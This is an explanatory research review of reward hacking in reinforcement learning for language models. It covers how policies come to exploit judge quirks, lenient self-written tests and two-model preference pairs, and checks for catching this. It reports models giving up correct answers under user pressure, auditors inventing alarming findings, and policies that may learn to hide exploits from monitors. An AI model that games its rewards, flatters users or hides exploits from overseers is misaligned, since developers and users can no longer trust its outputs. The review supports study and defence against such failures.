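The policy uses the same weights for every prompt, so whether it adopts the feature depends roughly on how valuable the feature looks on average. Suppose the bonus is 0.1, and prompt-specific errors change the feature's apparent value by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. Extra prompts average out these errors but not the bonus from the judge's quirk. Over 100 prompts, the average error has a standard deviation of 0.1, as large as the bonus, so the feature has a 16% chance of looking harmful. Over 10,000 prompts, that standard deviation falls to 0.01, and the feature is almost certain to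 look valuable.

More passes over the same 100 prompts would not average out the errors, because each prompt's error repeats on every pass. The policy can then learn that error along with the prompt, and a larger pool prevents this kind of memorising.

A developer can tell whether a policy has memorised its training prompts or learned a quirk of the judge by having the same judge score its responses to unused prompts. If the policy has memorised, it scores higher on the training prompts than on the unused ones. For example, the Linux agent that Normann and colleagues trained kept succeeding on its training scenarios while its success on held-out ones fell. If the policy has learned a quirk, its score rises on both sets, and only a different scorer can reveal the problem.

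Adding prompts to the policy's pool cannot reduce the reward model's quirks, though the experiments on over-optimisation suggest that training the reward model on more comparisons can.

### Sycophancy grows with the number of pairs

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* measures how one unwanted habit, dropping a correct answer when the user objects, grows with dataset size. After the model correctly answers a multiple-choice question from MMLU, the user challenges the answer without suggesting another. The researchers count how often the model switches to a wrong answer, over 1,000 questions and eleven wordings of the challenge, from "Are you sure?" to a demand that it correct itself immediately.

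They started from the 7B Olmo 3 Instruct model after supervised training and ran DPO on random subsets of its delta-learning pairs. Qwen3 32B wrote the better response in each pair, and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the worse one.

| Training pairs | Switches to a wrong answer | Rise over the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | |
| 10,000 | 14.3% | 1.8 points |
| 20,000 | 17.9% | 5.4 points |
| 50,000 | 27.3% | 14.8 points |
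| 75,000 | 31.1% | 18.6 points |
| 100,000 | 33.0% | 20.5 points |
| All 125,000 | 38.1% | 25.6 points |

At every size, the total rise averages 1.8 to 3 points per 10,000 pairs, with no sign of levelling off. The sampling error is at most one point either way, but it would be larger with a new set of questions. The table also has only one trained model at each size.

Each run made one pass over its subset, so the model trained on 125,000 pairs also received 12.5 times as many updates as the one trained on 10,000. The experiment can't show whether the extra pairs or the extra updates strengthened the habit. A developer who enlarges a dataset and still makes one full pass increases both the number of pairs and the number of updates.

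The pairs do not appear to teach the habit. Only 4% of the Olmo 3 preference data is multi-turn. The researchers found just 11 conversations in which the user corrects a fact, and giving in did not distinguish the better response from the worse one in any of them. A language model rated every pair and marked the better responses as agreeing with the user's position slightly less often (5.9%) than the worse ones (6.4%). When exactly one response endorsed a false assumption, the labels favoured that response only 10.6% of the time.

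The habit comes from the difference between the two models that wrote the responses. Qwen3 32B gives in on 13.6% of challenges and Qwen3 0.6B on 0.6%. When one model writes all the better responses and another writes all the worse ones, DPO favours anything the first does more often than the second, even if it doesn't make the response better. The researchers trained students on 15 different pairings of models. The log ratio of the two models' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates. When they swapped the labels, so that the 0.6B model's responses counted as better, the student gave in only 0.6% of the time.

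In place of a judge, these pairs use the rule that the larger model's response always wins, and sycophancy is one of that rule's quirks. Changing the rule had a larger effect than most changes in the number of pairs. The other main part of the Olmo 3 data also has 125,000 pairs, but their responses come from 23 models and GPT-4.1 judged them. Training on that part alone raised the rate to 21.1%, a rise about a third as large as the one from the two-model pairs.

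The Tülu 3 model gives an even closer comparison. Training on its own preference pairs, which came from many models and a judge, lowered its sycophancy rate from 11.4% to 7.0%. When the researchers kept the prompts but replaced the responses with ones from the two Qwen models, the rate rose to 27.0%. Because the prompts were the same, the size and variety of the prompt set can't explain the original model's lower rate. This fits Curci and colleagues' finding that pairs from only two models encourage shortcuts.

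Cleaning the data didn't help either. One method looks inside the model to find the pairs most responsible for a behaviour, but removing up to 60,000 of those pairs didn't reduce sycophancy. Under Olmo 3's training settings, the 25,000 pairs that another method picked as most likely to teach sycophancy had no more effect than 25,000 random ones. Each pair seems to contribute a little, which would explain why 10,000 pairs have such a small effect and why deleting the worst ones changes so little.

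### Exposure to a judge's mistakes

In online training, a policy has to produce an exploit before it can learn it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, used this to predict which of a judge's flaws a policy would exploit first. They studied 14 kinds of response that contain no real solution to a mathematics problem but that some judges mark as correct, such as nearly empty answers and bare claims to be right. For each pattern they calculated its exposure, the number of times per step that the starting policy would earn a reward with it:

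$$E = N \cdot \hat p \cdot a$$

The exposure is $N \hat p a$, where $N$ is the number of responses the policy writes per step, $\hat p$ is the share of those responses that follow a given pattern, and $a$ is the share of problems on which the judge wrongly accepts that pattern. If a policy writes 256 responses per step, 2% of them follow the pattern, and the judge wrongly accepts it on 60% of problems, the exposure is 256 × 0.02 × 0.60, or about three rewarded errors per step.

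Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, using one of seven judges as the only source of reward in each run. The policy learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only six and the highest production rate in only two. The judge's overall accuracy was also a poor predictor of exploitation. Of two related judges, the policy exploited the more accurate one in all three runs with hard problems and the less accurate one in only one.

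Exposure also predicted when exploitation began. A policy received between 234 and 804 rewards for a pattern before it began to exploit it noticeably, and the number of steps this took was roughly inversely proportional to exposure. At a constant three rewards per step, this would take between 78 and 268 steps, but in practice it takes fewer because each reward makes the pattern more common.

The formula does not include the size of the prompt pool, and Lyu and colleagues never varied it. Their two training pools, one of hard problems and one of easy ones, each had 2,229 prompts. Each run drew 32 prompts per step for 300 steps, or 9,600 in all, so it used each prompt about 4.3 times. A pool of 9,600 similar problems used once each would have had the same exposure.

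A pool of that size could still prevent memorising. Suppose a judge accepts some bad answer on only 0.4% of problems. In 9,600 draws, the policy would meet such problems about 38 times with either pool. With the smaller pool, it would meet the same nine problems about four times each and have a chance to learn them, whereas with the larger pool it would meet 38 different problems once each. This difference hardly matters if the judge accepts the bad answer almost everywhere. Qwen3.6 35B, one of the judges in the study, accepted a nearly empty answer on 84.7% of 471 test problems, so a policy had little to memorise about individual problems.

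A larger pool can raise the risk indirectly if the developer uses it to train for longer. Only 19 of 174,760 responses from the original policy followed any of these patterns. Even if a judge accepted every one, the exposure would be below 0.03. At that constant rate, collecting 234 rewards would take more than 8,000 steps, and the three runs that started from such a policy showed no exploitation in 300 steps. The 8,000-step figure is a rough extrapolation, since the rate could rise during training or the pattern could vanish.

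The researchers had to make the patterns more common to see any exploitation within 300 steps, so they included them in a short round of supervised training. In the main runs, about a quarter of the training examples contained a pattern, far more than an ordinary dataset would have. But exposure also identified the right pattern in six further runs where only 3 to 3.8% of the examples contained one.

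### Are easy or hard prompts riskier?

The effect of extra prompts on the risk may depend on how difficult they are, and the evidence seems to conflict. Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation in 12 of the 21 runs that combined hard problems with a policy trained on the patterns, and in none of the 12 runs with easy problems. The ByteDance team that added five million prompts to its pool found that exploitation was most common and most severe on prompts with high scores, and got better results by keeping the lowest-scoring tenth.

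In the runs with hard problems, GRPO's arithmetic made exploits pay. The average advantage of a pattern that the judge accepts with probability $a$, when it accepts a share $q$ of all the policy's responses, is approximately

$$\frac{a - q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

If the judge accepts a pattern 60% of the time, training reinforces it on hard problems, where the judge accepts about 20% of all responses and the pattern's average advantage is +1.0. On easy problems, where the judge accepts about 65% of all responses, the pattern's average advantage is −0.1, and training discourages it because an honest attempt succeeds more often than the pattern does.

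Differences in reward design could explain much of the conflict. In the mathematics runs, a response passed or failed, so a correct answer to an easy problem earned the full reward and an exploit could not earn more. ByteDance's reward model gave graded scores, so a response with inflated wording could outscore an honest one that was as good as the reference, however easy the prompt. ByteDance also trained with PPO, which doesn't magnify a rare success by dividing rewards by the spread within each prompt's group.

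The two teams also sorted their prompts differently. Lyu and colleagues called a problem easy if a rule-based check showed that the original policy usually solved it. ByteDance sorted prompts by the reward model's score, which tends to put prompts with overrated responses at the top. If true quality and scoring errors vary independently and equally across prompts, then on average half of a high-scoring prompt's lead over the mean score is error. A high score can therefore mean that the prompt is easy or that the policy is already exploiting the reward model's errors on it.

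Neither team changed only the reward, so this explanation remains untested. Training on the easy mathematics problems with a graded reward would test it directly. The hard and easy problems also came from different sources in different proportions, which adds a smaller uncertainty.

Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, offer more evidence that the form of the reward matters. They trained a model to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. When the reward scored one investigation at a time, the trained model learned to invent alarming findings or state conclusions it had not established. A judge that compared two investigations of the same target was harder to exploit. But comparison isn't enough, since ByteDance's reward model also compared each response with another.

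Rosu and Wang also found that the right kind of extra prompt can counteract a quirk. They had to add targets with no planted behaviour to keep false alarms low, and their best version spent half of its training on them. The researchers knew which targets these were, so they knew that any finding invented about one was wrong. A thousand more targets with planted behaviours probably would not have had the same effect. In the scoring formula, these prompts turn the bonus $b$ into a penalty on part of the pool.

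### What brings a quirk on sooner

Wang and colleagues planted known quirks in a judge to see when a policy would find them. They trained Qwen3 4B on two datasets with rubrics, one of precise instructions and one of health questions. The reward was an ordinary judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 if the response had a certain feature. They tested four features one at a time: particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a fixed output format. They also recorded the score without the bonus, so they could see when the reward stopped reflecting quality.

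The policy learned to exploit the quirk in six of the eight combinations, starting between steps 68 and 478. In the other two, it never did so during the run, possibly because the feature was too rare in responses to those prompts. On a health benchmark, training with the ordinary judge raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

The kind of prompt seemed to affect the timing. The policy began to exploit the preference for particular words at step 116 on the instruction dataset but only at step 460 on the health questions. Wang and colleagues think the difference comes from how often the feature accompanies good answers early in training, because training then reinforces both. They measured this with an odds ratio, which is above 1 if the feature is more common in successful responses than in unsuccessful ones. The ratio was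 1.09 for the instructions and 0.57 for the health questions, and across all six combinations a lower ratio generally went with a later start. New prompts could therefore make a quirk appear sooner or later, depending on which responses do well on them.

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied the timing on a larger scale, with 325 training runs on coding problems. The flaw was in the tests rather than a judge. In most runs, the policy could earn full reward by writing its own lenient test function instead of solving the problem. The researchers defined the onset as the first step at which at least half of the responses were exploits.

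To predict the onset, they built a simulator that tracks how likely the policy is to solve, exploit or fail each problem. Rewarding an exploit on one problem can make exploits more likely on the others, by an amount the simulator learns from earlier runs. This spread between prompts distinguishes a shared flaw from a memorised answer. The simulator was fitted to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model. It then predicted the median onset for a 4-billion-parameter model with an average error of 11.3% across eight training recipes it had not seen.

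Several choices that leave the pool unchanged shifted the onset a great deal. More rollouts per problem made it earlier, probably because the policy was then more likely to sample the exploit. Starting with easy problems also made it earlier. That order leaves the hard problems, where correct answers are rare, to the end. On the same set of problems, four orderings that the team chose with the simulator's help delayed the onset by an average of 96.6% compared with four standard orderings.

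Deng and colleagues compared different policies and training recipes, and found that a policy that exploited the tests more often before training did not always reach the onset sooner. That doesn't contradict the exposure result, which is based on comparing patterns within one policy and also on how often the judge accepts each pattern.

### The missing experiment on pool size

None of these studies of flawed rewards isolates the effect of pool size. Wang and colleagues changed the quirk and the dataset. Lyu and colleagues changed the judge, the patterns and the difficulty. Deng and colleagues mainly changed the model, the order of the problems, the rollouts and the learning rate. The ByteDance experiment enlarged the pool, but with prompts from new sources, so it also changed the kind of prompt.

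A direct test would be to plant a known quirk in a judge and train on pools of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 prompts from a single source. Every run would draw 100,000 prompts, using each one 100 times, ten times or once, with the same batch size and number of rollouts. If the exposure formula holds, the policy should learn a shared quirk at about the same step in every run, and the gap between its scores on training prompts and unused prompts should shrink as the pool grows.

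Such a test would need repeated runs at each pool size. Deng and colleagues used the median onset of five real runs to predict the onset in five more runs with the same recipe, and the average error was 23.5%. With only one run per pool size, a difference about that large could be due to chance.

### Varied training and reward-seeking

A more general worry is that varied training could teach a model to work out what its scorer rewards. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) models mathematically why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, including seeking reward for its own sake.

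To see why this could happen, suppose a run divides 1,000 updates equally among several training environments (kinds of task, each scored in its own way). A habit useful in only one environment gets stronger only when the run trains on that environment, while a general habit also gets a fifth of the benefit from each update on the others.

| Environments | Updates for a habit specific to one | Equivalent updates for a general habit in each |
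|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 280 |
| 100 | 10 | 208 |

With ten times as many environments, the specific habit gets a tenth as much training, while the general one still gets about three-quarters as much. General habits such as checking one's work can be desirable. Reasoning about what the grader will reward is also a general habit, but it leads to good behaviour only where the grader is right.

The earlier essay *Physics of RL* explores the idea with a simulated toy model. The policy can respond with or without reasoning about the reward, and it can get better at the task either way. What it learns in one environment partly carries over to similar ones. With enough environments, reward-seeking can take over even if it was very rare at the start. The rarer it was, the more environments this takes, and the boundary where reward-seeking takes over is close to a straight line on a log-log plot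 of initial rarity against number of environments.

This result depends on the assumptions that reasoning about the reward gives an advantage on average and that it carries over between environments at least as well as ordinary skills do. The simulation also counts environments rather than prompts. Another 100,000 problems of the same kind with the same checker would add little variety of environments, while 1,000 prompts spread over 50 kinds of task could add a lot.

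The evidence from language models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run and taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader rewarded. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce the effect with published versions of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. Olmo 3's pool covers mathematics, code, precise instructions and chat, so a moderately varied pool evidently doesn't always produce a measurable effect. But this was one person's replication on a different model, and neither experiment compared more and less varied training.

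### Checks for any pool size

The most useful check is a scorer that is not used in training. Lyu and colleagues used a rule that compared the policy's final answer with the reference answer. Every ten steps, the policy answered 100 reserved problems twice, and the researchers counted the responses that the judge accepted but the rule marked wrong. They treated a rise of five percentage points in two tests in a row as the start of exploitation.

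This check needs the same number of responses whether the pool has 2,000 prompts or two million, as long as the sample represents the pool. If 2% of the policy's responses contain an exploit that the second scorer can recognise, a random sample of 50 responses misses it 36% of the time, and a sample of 200 less than 2% of the time. Keeping the check's prompts out of training, as well as the second scorer, lets the same check catch memorising.

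For open-ended tasks, the second scorer usually has to be another judge, which may share the first one's quirks. In the experiments with planted quirks, one model trained with the bonus for self-praise scored 23.7 on a test of precise instruction-following, compared with 33.3 for the model trained without it. On ArenaHard, where an outside language model judges chat responses, the self-praising model scored higher, 10.5 to 8.5. That difference may be noise, but the judge's scores didn't reflect the decline in instruction-following. Wang and colleagues suspect that the judge favored some of the same features.

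However, judges from the same family don't necessarily share a flaw. The Qwen3.6 judge accepted a nearly empty answer on 84.7% of problems, but the newer Qwen3.8 27B never accepted it. A developer can measure how much two judges' flaws overlap before training by giving both the same known bad answers. Having people read some of the highest-scoring responses is another safeguard, and is how the ByteDance team discovered its problem.

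The second scorer's results should stay out of the reward. Deng and colleagues, citing earlier research, warn that a policy trained against a monitor may learn to hide its exploits from that monitor. If the second scorer contributes to the reward, the developer needs a third scorer to check the result.

A developer can estimate exposure before training. Lyu and colleagues did this by sampling 4,000 responses from the starting policy, about 5% as many as a training run generates, and testing how often the judge accepts each known pattern. The estimate can't cover patterns nobody has thought of, and fixing the most exposed flaw may delay exploitation only slightly. When the researchers blocked the pattern the policy had come to exploit in one run and repeated the training, the policy exploited another pattern only 10 or 20 steps later than it had exploited the first.

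Offline training needs a different check, because the quirk may already be in the models that write the responses. A developer can measure those models' habits first and avoid pairing two models if the one that writes the better responses has much more of an unwanted habit than the other. A small trial run is less reliable. In the sycophancy experiment, a trial with 10,000 pairs would have shown a rise of 1.8 points, which would have been easy to dismiss, but the full dataset produced a rise of 25.6 points.
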